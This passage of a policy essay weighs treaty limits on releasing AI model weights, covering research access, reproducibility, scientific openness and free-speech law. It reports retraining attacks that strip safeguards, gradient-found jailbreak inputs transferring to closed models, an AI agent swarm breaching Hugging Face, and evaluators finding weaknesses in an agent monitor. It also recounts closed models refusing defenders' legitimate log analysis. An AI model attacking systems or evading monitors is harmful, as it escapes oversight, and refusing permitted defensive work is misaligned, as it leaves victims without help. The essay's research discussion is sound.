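A better precedent is the reserve of reactor fuel that the IAEA has kept in Kazakhstan since 2019 for member states that lose their ordinary supply and cannot buy fuel elsewhere. An AI agreement could set up a similar reserve of approved models and computing time outside the United States and China, with published rules on who could use it. Copying the models would cost almost nothing, so most of the money would go to computing. The reserve would address much of the fear that access could be cut off, but it would not give states the strongest models, and every additional site that held closed weights would increase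 the risk of a leak.

Scher and colleagues' best reply is that their cap binds the haves too. They list the loss of the American lead in AI among the plan's drawbacks. The MIRI draft would require the United States and China to stop large training runs as soon as the agreement took effect, with inspectors checking that they had, whereas the NPT only had the five nuclear powers promise to disarm later. The draft is fairer than the NPT on this point. It would still leave most of the existing models and data centers where they are, and the coalition could exempt particular projects from the cap. If most exemptions went to American and Chinese projects, the draft would lose most of its advantage in fairness.

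### What the NPT's record suggests

States will not necessarily reject a treaty because it is unequal. The NPT has 191 parties. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but only four countries besides the original five have nuclear weapons today. South Africa dismantled the few bombs it had built and joined the treaty in 1991. Many governments evidently preferred an unfair treaty to a world of many nuclear states. If they became equally afraid of superintelligence, they might accept an unfair AI treaty for the same reason.

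The NPT's members have a poorer record of keeping promises to the have-nots. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspectors, while the nuclear powers accepted neither inspectors nor a date for disarmament. A government considering an AI agreement would therefore be wise to demand its share of computing power on signing and to put little weight on benefits promised for later.

The agreement Scher and colleagues propose also has less room for unfairness than the NPT, which survived although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues write that any country outside their agreement that created even one superintelligence would be about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. Even one determined holdout would therefore be too dangerous to accept, so the agreement's members would have to persuade or coerce countries like India.

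The nuclear precedents for coercion are discouraging. Exporters restricted nuclear sales to India for decades, then exempted it in 2008, even though it had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an NPT member, and President Trump has said the aim was to stop it from developing a nuclear weapon. Governments without frontier laboratories could fear similar treatment under an AI agreement, and would have good reason to bargain hard before joining one.

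The sponsors of a release limit would have to persuade the same governments while offering them less. They would be asking India and Brazil to give up free models while American and Chinese laboratories kept improving their own. Any government that refused could host the model weights for everyone else.

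## Would a limit hinder safety and security research?

Governments without a frontier laboratory want published weights so they can use the models, while researchers also want to examine how the models work. In the July letter, Nvidia and its co-signatories argue that this research could make AI safer because outsiders can find flaws and develop safeguards. Amodei thinks open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Both sides were discussing American policy, but a treaty would affect researchers more than an American ban because they could not turn to new weights from foreign laboratories.

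### What researchers do with the weights

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations, and passes them through many layers of weights before it produces each word. A paying customer normally sees only the words. A researcher who has the weights can also:

- read the activations, for instance to see whether the model has worked out something about the user;
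- change the activations or the weights and watch how the answer changes, which helps to establish what causes a behavior;
- compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output, and use them to search automatically for inputs that make the model fail;
- retrain the model, to learn whether its safeguards survive and whether it has abilities it doesn't normally display.

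*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares what auditors can do with black-box access, where they can only question a model as a customer would, and white-box access, where they have full use of its internals. An auditor with only black-box access may find a flaw but can never rule one out, because the next question might expose it. The auditor also cannot easily tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

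In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. The auditor can ask it questions, which may or may not turn up cases where it does. An auditor with access to the model's activations can also train a simple program to guess the user's politics from them. If the program can't, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a list of good answers, but it isn't conclusive, because a better program might find a signal that the first one missed.

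Querying a model without downloading it has advantages too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for any informative audit, because it tests the system people use and works on any model. Downloading a model reveals nothing about the filters a company puts around its own service.

Casper and colleagues argue for giving auditors deeper access, which doesn't require publishing the weights. An auditor who could run any process on the weights through the developer's servers could use every white-box technique they list, but couldn't copy the weights. If every serious researcher had such access, a release limit would hinder research very little.

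They also want auditors to see the training data, the code and the developer's internal test results. Open-weight releases often leave these out, so researchers who study how training shapes a model need complete open-source releases or must train their own models.

### Removing dangerous biology before training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did the latter. The team, from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, wanted a safeguard that would survive retraining by strangers. Developers usually add safeguards at the end of training, and earlier studies had consistently undone these within several hundred steps of retraining. O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning the dangerous material at all:

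1. *Filter the data.* They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could help with weapons. Their strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the main collection.
2. *Train the models.* They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each on 550 billion tokens of text, including one on unfiltered data for comparison.
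3. *Test what the models know.* They used questions about harmless facts related to biological weapons. The original four-option test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, so they dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question.
4. *Attack the models.* They retrained the models on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of biology, for 10,000 steps. This took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips.

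The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best earlier safeguards, and they did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. One earlier safeguard scrambles the model's processing of harmful text. Ordinary retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled it but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

The method has a large gap, because a filtered model could still answer a question when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might. Adding the scrambling safeguard helped, but nothing they tried withstood retraining and supplied passages together. They also admit that 10,000 steps of retraining isn't much, because anyone able to run 100 can probably run thousands more. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good data to retrain on.

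The July letter could have cited this study. Several closed laboratories say they filter their training data too, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result. Outsiders can check the team's own filtering because it published its models and code, though not the dangerous documents. Little is known about how filtered and unfiltered models differ internally, and the team hopes that interpretability researchers, who study models' inner workings, will use the published models to find out.

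The result also matters for the limits themselves. If a developer could build a strong model that had never learned dangerous biology, a regulator might safely allow its release after testing it with its refusals removed.

But the study is weak evidence that a release limit would hinder research, because O'Brien and colleagues did not need anyone's frontier weights. Their models are less capable than other open models of the same size, so a limit on frontier releases would not cover them. The MIRI draft's training rules would cover them, because each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train by the usual rule of thumb (six FLOP per weight per token). That is more than twice the level at which American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run. The filtering alone used a cluster of 80 H100 chips, five times as many as the draft allows outside a monitored facility. If the team kept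 the same ratio of text to weights, it could repeat the experiment on models of up to about 46 billion weights before reaching 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Unlike scientists, security staff may have to use a strong model immediately on material that looks criminal. Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The attacker was a swarm of AI agents. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) recounts that OpenAI announced five days after the disclosure that the agents ran on two of its own models.

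The agents left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's staff first tried to reconstruct the attack by sending the log to leading closed models through their commercial interfaces. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards did not distinguish investigators from attackers. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. During that analysis, the attacker's data, including stolen passwords, stayed inside the company.

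Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that defenders need tools that won't flag their accounts in the middle of an attack or refuse to examine malicious code. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said.

The case shows that safeguards on closed models can block a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that the defender can use an open model instead. This is awkward for advocates of a release limit, because the limit would not have stopped the attack, which came from a closed laboratory's models. If the limit had covered GLM-5.2, it would also have taken away the tool the victim used.

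One incident can't show how often this happens or prove that the model had to be public. A closed provider could approve hospitals, banks and companies like Hugging Face in advance and relax its filters for them, though they would still have to send their passwords to an outside company during a break-in. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines, but says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

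Nobody seems to have tested whether a weaker model could have done the same work. Reading a log is probably easier than carrying out the attack that produced it. Under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a model with 27 billion weights would be enough for victims with less hardware. Another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four small machines, but didn't say whether the smaller model would be enough. If it is, defenders could rely on models that are already public for some time after a limit took effect. They would be worse off later if attackers got much stronger closed models while defenders' tools stayed the same.

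### Access without a copy

Advocates of limits usually reply that researchers can work on closed models under supervision. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which gave this idea its name, proposes that developers let people use a model without giving them enough information to rebuild or alter it. The developer decides who may use the model and for what, watches for abuse, and can withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

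He thinks publishing only part of a system is a poor alternative. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot without the final piece of code that produces text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could find substitute code online, so the omission stopped only people who didn't look for it. In his view, no amount of information allows the good uses of a model and prevents the bad ones.

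Shevlane suggests two ways for researchers to study a closed model's internals. They could send the developer a program that analyzes the model, and the developer would run it and return the results. Or the developer could give approved researchers a more powerful interface, on condition that they don't share anything that would help others rebuild the model. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which researchers first write and test their programs on a mock model. Casper and colleagues also warn that a useful research interface is hard to secure, because someone who collects enough of a model's internal calculations may be able to work out the weights.

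Researchers could also work at the developer's offices, where they could use the weights freely without taking them away. Casper and colleagues compare this to financial audits and to the IAEA's inspections of nuclear sites, where outsiders handle secrets under strict contracts.

A release limit would create a problem for many universities, because they can publish a model for almost nothing but can't afford to run a secure service for other people to use it. Shevlane partly foresaw this problem and suggests a central organization that would host models from many developers and decide who may use each one.

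### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, most outsiders got far less access than Shevlane proposed. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote that external evaluators often receive limited access and information, and little time. They added that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic then provided company computers, office space and access to internal systems to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest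 tier need the company's approval to publish anything.

Even METR may not see the model's architecture, the design that determines how its weights fit together. Anyone who downloads an open model gets the architecture, because the model won't run without it. It is unclear how much interpretability work METR could do without seeing the architecture.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms:

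- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, to look for signs that models might secretly work against their developers.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it can't tell the public its results for models used only inside the company.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
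- Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings.

He welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise, because the projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That seems right if "employee-level" has its usual meaning. The evaluators will still see things that published weights would not reveal, including training records and tests of unreleased models. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. An outsider could not have found these weaknesses, even with the weights of every OpenAI model.

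Independence is harder to secure, because the companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic's first choice, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with it and will be paid for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratory. Employees may also hesitate to talk to outsiders. OpenAI fired three safety researchers this autumn for mishandling sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

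### Borrowed access and owned weights

The arrangements differ in what researchers can examine and in what the company controls:

| Arrangement | Depth | Independence | Cost to researchers | Repeatability | Who is refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid interface | Questions and answers, sometimes limited retraining | Company can close the account | Fees for each query | Lost when the company changes the model | Anyone who breaks the terms of service |
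| Research interface | Potentially any test that doesn't require a copy | Company approves users or programs | Low if the company pays for computing | Requires the company to keep old versions | Applicants the company doesn't trust |
| On-site work | Potentially the whole model | Company sets the contract | Travel and staff time | Requires another visit | People who can't travel or pass vetting |
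| Embedded evaluation | Models, records and staff, within an agreed scope | Company chooses evaluators and can redact | Months of skilled work | Very difficult for anyone else | Everyone the company doesn't choose |
| Owned weights | The whole model, but no internal records | Developer has no say | Free to download, sometimes expensive to run | Anyone can use the identical file | People without enough chips |

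Repeatability is the clearest advantage of having a copy of a model's weights. A doctoral student who doubts a result can test the same file years later, whereas a company may have changed or retired its model by then. Researchers who have the weights also don't need to convince a company that their question is worth asking. Embedded evaluators study the risks that they and the company agreed on, which are unlikely to include a strange idea from an unknown researcher.

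For the largest models, the cost of hardware means a free research interface would probably reach more academics than a free download does. The retraining attack in *Deep Ignorance* needed only two chips, but a model as large as Kimi K3 needs dozens of H100s, which most university groups don't have.

A treaty could reduce the companies' control over access. Shevlane suggests that governments require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access, and a treaty could oblige its members to do this. If Shevlane's central organization kept an unchanged copy of every model with published results, others could repeat the work. Without such requirements, a release limit would leave researchers with only the access that companies chose to offer.

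### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers who depend on a company's interface can lose access for doing their research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the leading companies' terms of service forbid many of the tests that safety researchers want to run. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Longpre and colleagues also describe a strong impression that people who know OpenAI's staff get into its access programs more easily. This impression comes from informal conversations with colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem was.

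They ask companies for a "safe harbor" with two parts. The legal part is a promise not to sue people who test a company's models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. The technical part is a promise not to suspend their accounts, and the company could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies.

Progress on protecting outside researchers has been slow. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. A month later, 34 specialists in computing, law and policy called for protections and a shared system for reporting flaws, according to the Knight Institute. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with security researchers, published a standard promise of legal protection that companies can adopt. The promise builds partly on the US Justice Department's 2022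 decision to stop charging people who do security research in good faith, CyberScoop reports.

These promises would matter more under a release limit, because more researchers would have to work through company accounts. They would not provide deeper access, since a company can promise never to sue a researcher and still refuse to share the model's activations. They also bind only the company that makes them. Miotti's draft would forbid even possessing a large model, so a researcher with an old copy would need protection against the government, which a company's promise cannot provide.

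### Would older and smaller models do?

Under a release limit, researchers could still study models already published and any new ones below the threshold. How much they would lose depends on whether findings from those models also apply to the strongest models.

Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude-2 came from work on open models. The attackers used an open model's gradients to find inputs that broke its safeguards, often strings of text that look like gibberish, and then tried the same inputs on the closed models. The inputs apparently worked because the open and closed models were similar enough to share weaknesses. This method helps researchers who can't get a closed model's gradients, but criminals can use it too.

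Filtering dangerous knowledge also seems to work on models of more than one size. O'Brien and colleagues say that Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025, using models with up to 500 million weights and up to 500 steps of hostile retraining. *Deep Ignorance* used models about 14 times as large and attacks 20 times as long. But Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and O'Brien and colleagues leave how filtering works at greater scale to future research.

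Other results don't transfer even between small models. Two groups filtered toxic or generally harmful text out of the training data of models with fewer than 2 billion weights, and found that this sometimes made the models easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues tested one group's models and found that filtering did not consistently protect them against retraining. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. If they are right, the kind of harm explains the difference in results better than model size does, but nobody has tested this on a frontier model.

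Older models are probably good enough for inventing methods, such as a new way to read activations or filter data. But an auditor can't use them to determine whether a particular new model is safe, and researchers can't learn much from them about abilities that only the strongest models have, such as carrying out a long cyberattack.

Research on published models would lose relevance faster under a release limit than under a training cap, because only the release limit would let the most advanced closed models keep improving beyond the published ones. The cap would do more harm to work like *Deep Ignorance*, which depends on training new models.

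Embedded evaluators could test how well research on older models applies to the laboratories' newest ones by repeating a dozen methods that academics developed on published models. If the results mostly matched, researchers could rely on older weights and occasional checks on the newest models. If they often differed, a release limit would cut most scientists off from the models they most need to understand, and its sponsors would have to offer them far better access than Anthropic and OpenAI have so far.

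## Does scientific openness require publishing weights?

Better access to closed models would not satisfy every objector, because some think research has to be open to count as science. OSI argues that every AI system in the news exists because researchers shared their work. In Kommersant's *Победа открытых весов*, an August 2026 article about the July letter, Maxim Bolotskikh of the consultancy Yakov & Partners says that open publication lets many teams check and improve the same work instead of repeating it. Neither was discussing a treaty, but by their reasoning, an agreement between governments to keep weights secret would break a rule that science depends on.

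OSI's main example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google researchers described in a public paper in 2017. A release limit would still allow researchers to publish such a paper. Article VIII of the MIRI draft might forbid it, because the article restricts research on much more efficient designs. The history of AI is therefore better evidence against the draft's research rules than against a limit on weights.

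### Where the principle comes from

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of scientific openness in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which describes four norms that scientists feel bound to follow. Under one of them, which he called "communism", findings belong to the whole community and the discoverer gets only recognition. "Secrecy is the antithesis of this norm," he wrote. Under another, organized skepticism, scientists should judge every claim by evidence and logic. Merton thought fraud was rare in science because experts could check one another's results, but outsiders can't fully check a claim about a model they can't use.

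Merton was describing scientists' values, not their legal rights. By "substantive findings" he meant hypotheses, regularities and laws. His example of a scientist who broke the norm is Henry Cavendish, whom others criticized for withholding his discoveries, not his equipment. Merton also saw that the norm conflicts with treating technology as private property.

International law gives scientific openness some protection. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires governments to respect the freedom that research needs. *General comment No. 25* (2020), from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, interprets this to mean that scientists have, in principle, a right to publish their results. A government may limit the right by law, for the general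 welfare, if it uses the "least restrictive" method that would work and the burden doesn't outweigh the benefit. Limits on the content of research carry "a strict burden of justification". The covenant binds China, which has ratified it, but not the United States, which has only signed it.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, calls its *Recommendation on Open Science* (2021) the first international standard-setting instrument on open science. 193 countries adopted it, though it isn't binding and the United States was not a UNESCO member at the time. The *Recommendation* asks for open publications, data and software, but allows exceptions. "Access restrictions need to be proportionate and justified", and the permitted grounds include national security, public order, privacy and intellectual property. Authorities may also let holders share some data or code only "among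 specific users according to defined access criteria".

The exception for intellectual property lets a company keep its weights secret for commercial reasons. If open science required everyone to publish weights, OpenAI and Anthropic would already be violating it. The July letter's signatories don't accuse them of that, and want developers to be free to publish if they choose. The right to publish results supports that freedom much better than it supports a duty to publish. National constitutions may protect the freedom further.

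### When a company withdraws the model

The most practical argument for open weights is that nobody outside a company can repeat an experiment on a closed model once the company has changed or withdrawn it.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The June version called almost every number composite, and since half of them were, calling them all composite would score 50 percent. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, which had raised the March version's score by 24 points. The drop therefore reflects a change in behavior as well as in skill, but either change would undermine an attempt to repeat a March experiment in June.

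Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured the problem on a much larger scale, using the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers published between 2022 and March 2026. The abstracts named models 8,931 times. Closed commercial models accounted for 77.7 percent of these mentions and open-weight models for 12.2 percent. In 41.6 percent of the mentions, the company had withdrawn the model before the paper appeared or was due to withdraw it within the following two years. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had retired it.

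Wolfrath and colleagues counted retirements but did not rerun any experiments. They used a closed model, GPT-4o, to extract the names from the abstracts. Most of the scientists in their sample evidently accepted the risk, since several capable open models were available by 2024.

Models can disappear even faster. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) is a self-audit of a study that tested 15 models in late May and early June 2026. By August 17, the hosting service had withdrawn ten of them.

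Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, reviewed 85 software engineering papers from 2024 and tried to repeat 18 that used OpenAI models and had shared their materials. They got five to run and fully reproduced none. Retired models hindered at least four of the 18 attempts, but missing files were a more common obstacle. One of the five papers had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9 percent of Python programs into other languages, but Angermeir and colleagues never got above 56 percent in 15 runs. The paper didn't specify the version of GPT-4, so it is hard to tell whether the model had changed.

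Open weights would not have made most of this research reproducible. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data and another 15 had gaps that nobody could fill.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a closed model is enough for work that doesn't need repeating, such as showing that something is possible or producing an answer others can check, like a mathematical proof. To measure or compare models, researchers would need the company to let them select an exact version, keep it available for a reasonable period and give credible assurances that it hadn't changed. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that did all this. They also think some questions require more than weights. If the training data included the test questions, for example, a high score may mean only that the model remembered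 the answers.

*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) suggests including at least one open model in every study of a proprietary model. Researchers could still do this under a release limit, though with aging open models.

These studies make a strong case for keeping a fixed copy of every model that scientists rely on and letting other scientists use it, but they don't establish that everyone must be able to download it. The central host that Shevlane suggests would be enough for most purposes, as long as a company had no say in who could check its claims.

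### A result, an instrument or a product?

Whether openness requires publishing weights also depends on the role they play, which can differ from one person to another. For a doctor who uses GPT-4 to sort patient notes for a study, the model is an instrument, while for OpenAI it is a product. O'Brien and colleagues wrote their paper about models they had trained without data on dangerous biology, so the weights were part of their result.

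If model weights are a scientific instrument, like a telescope, then scientists need fair access to the model more than they need a copy. Astronomers publish their findings and methods, but they don't have to give readers a telescope. Outsiders apply for observing time, and many observatories release the raw observations after the original team has had a period of exclusive use. UNESCO likewise lists major scientific equipment among the facilities that researchers should share. But observing time is scarce and weights cost almost nothing to copy, so their owner needs a reason other than scarcity to ration them.

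If weights are more like a dataset, researchers should normally publish them, because readers can't check a paper's conclusions without the data behind them. Even then there are exceptions, such as patient records, which hospitals don't post online. UNESCO recommends "mediated access" in such cases, so that approved researchers can still work with the data.

A pathogen sample is the closest match for a dangerous model, because people can multiply it and nobody can recall it once it has spread. Anyone can read the genetic sequence of smallpox, but only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the virus, under the oversight of the World Health Organization (WHO). A developer following this example would publish a model's design and test results but withhold the weights. The comparison is unfair in one way, because few people have a use for smallpox and millions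 have a use for a capable model. It also breaks down because publishing a model's full weights releases the working model, whereas publishing a virus's sequence does not release the virus, although laboratories can increasingly build the virus from its sequence.

Regulators have more freedom when weights are a product. The UN committee says that precaution applies more broadly to the uses of science than to research itself, and that governments can act without full scientific certainty against harm that is "serious and effectively irreversible". A release limit that covered only frontier models would mainly affect models that companies trained as products. The argument from scientific openness is strongest for universities and nonprofits, which rarely train models that large, so it would be a much stronger objection to a limit that also covered smaller models.

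### The physicists' silence on fission

Nuclear physicists tried to limit their own publications soon after German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who feared a German bomb, asked colleagues in several countries to keep their work on chain reactions secret. Szilard's plan failed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its finding that fission releases extra neutrons, which made a chain reaction plausible.

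In 1940, with Europe at war, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organized a second attempt through the US National Research Council. Journal editors sent papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which asked authors to hold back anything of military value. They cooperated, though no law required it. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper suggesting that neutrons could turn ordinary uranium into a new nuclear fuel, and a group at Berkeley held back its reports on that fuel, plutonium.

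The journal *Physical Review* printed the papers in 1946. It had recorded when it received them, so their authors kept the credit for being first. The US government had already published a general account of the bomb project, the Smyth Report, in August 1945. However, a 1946 act of Congress made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, with no end date.

Withholding fission research also gave a clue to its purpose. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

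### The dispute over bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the conclusions but that only approved researchers get the details needed to repeat the work.

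The board had no power to enforce its advice, but both journals held the papers while the argument continued. In February 2012 a WHO meeting of experts favored full publication after a delay. The board examined revised versions in March and reversed its advice, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*, which he did under protest. Both papers came out by the end of June with the methods and mutations included.

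The plan to give approved researchers the details failed partly because officials had no workable system for choosing the recipients and sending them the information. Anyone who proposes a release limit with exceptions for scientists should have such a system running before the limit takes effect.

Scientists accepted a delay in both cases, so their norms evidently allow some limits even on publishing results, where the case for openness is strongest. But the physicists failed in 1939 because one group refused, and succeeded in 1940 when they shared a wartime fear. A limit on releasing weights could also fail if one group refused.

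### Reasons, review and an end date

Scientific openness therefore allows some limits on weights, but it counts against a limit if its sponsors give no reasons for it or never review it. The UN committee says governments should keep measures that set science back "only insofar as they are necessary".

A release limit could pass the committee's test if an authority found a dangerous capability in a particular model and explained why a delay or supervised access would not be enough. A ban on every model above a certain size would be less likely to pass, because it would also cover harmless ones. The MIRI draft's Article VIII faces the strictest test because it restricts the content of research. Even if a fixed cap on computation can't last without an article like this, Scher and colleagues would still need to show that a narrower ban would not work.

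Neither the committee nor UNESCO requires a fixed end date. UNESCO notes that the need for a restriction may change, so holders may later open or close their data. Weights cannot be closed again once released, which is a good reason to begin cautiously and review often. For a single model, a limit could lapse after a year unless the authority published new evidence of danger. Automatic expiry would be riskier for a training cap, because one government could end the cap by refusing to renew it, however dangerous further training had become.

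International drug control shows the risk of leaving limits unrevised for too long. The UN committee says the drug conventions have impaired research on some substances and that some classifications had little scientific support. In 1961 governments put cannabis in the strictest category, for especially dangerous drugs with little medical value. They voted 27 to 25 to remove it from that category in December 2020, after doctors had begun prescribing a cannabis compound for severe epilepsy. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could veto a change to the training thresholds, so an outdated limit might last just as long.

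## Are published weights protected speech?

To enforce a treaty limit on releasing weights, the United States would need a domestic law that stops its developers from publishing them, and a developer could challenge that law in court. The court could strike it down even if scientists were willing to accept the limit. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and open-source developers have argued since the 1990s that this protects computer code. In 2024 a group led by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla warned NTIA that export controls on publishing weights might violate the amendment. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) quotes the warning and argues that it is wrong. Both were discussing American export rules rather than a treaty.

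### Encryption software in court

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Exporting it required a licence, and officials came to treat posting it on the internet as exporting it. The rules did not cover printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press published the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, which people in other countries could buy and scan.

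Several programmers and professors sued, and their cases went to federal appeals courts. Each of these courts covers one region, called a circuit, and can disagree with the others.

*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish either the source code or a paper describing the algorithm. The Ninth Circuit ruled for him two to one. The majority wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations", and that the code was still expression even though a computer could also run it. It found the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no right to court review of a refusal. The dissenting judge called encryption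 source code a building tool. The majority did not decide whether the First Amendment also covers object code, the version that a computer runs and people rarely read. The opinion has no legal force because the court withdrew it a few months later to rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government let Bernstein post his code.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show students how computers work. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing code but required a licence for the software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. It also held that the government may regulate what code does if the rule passes a moderately demanding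 test called intermediate scrutiny. The judges sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules passed.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocks copy-protected DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted it online as both source and object code, and film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law. The Second Circuit treated both versions as speech when one programmer shares them with another, but upheld an order against posting them because the law applied only to the program's ability to unlock DVDs, which the court did not regard as speech.

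These courts protected code as expression but left the government considerable room to regulate what code does. Only Bernstein persuaded an appeals court to strike down a restriction, and the court later withdrew that opinion. Open-source developers who say that "code is speech" are right that these courts applied the First Amendment to code, but Corley lost even though the court treated his code as speech.

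### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents digital instructions that "may be used to program" a printer to make a gun. The company sued and lost in the Third Circuit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

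The judges agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that a court can't assume it does, because all code has a function. They rejected the comparison with a musical score, since nobody uses a score for a purely practical purpose. Laws against distributing ransomware, they noted, don't automatically violate the First Amendment. They thought the gun files were more like navigation charts, which courts have treated as tools that happen to contain information. In their view a publisher has to show that the restricted use of the code is expressive, and a court should consider:

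- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code;
- how people use it in practice;
- who is communicating with whom, for example one programmer with another or a person with a machine;
- whether its purpose is to perform a task, express an idea, or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

The Third Circuit never applied this list to the gun files. The company's complaint didn't explain what the files were or how people used them, and the company had declined a chance to add the details.

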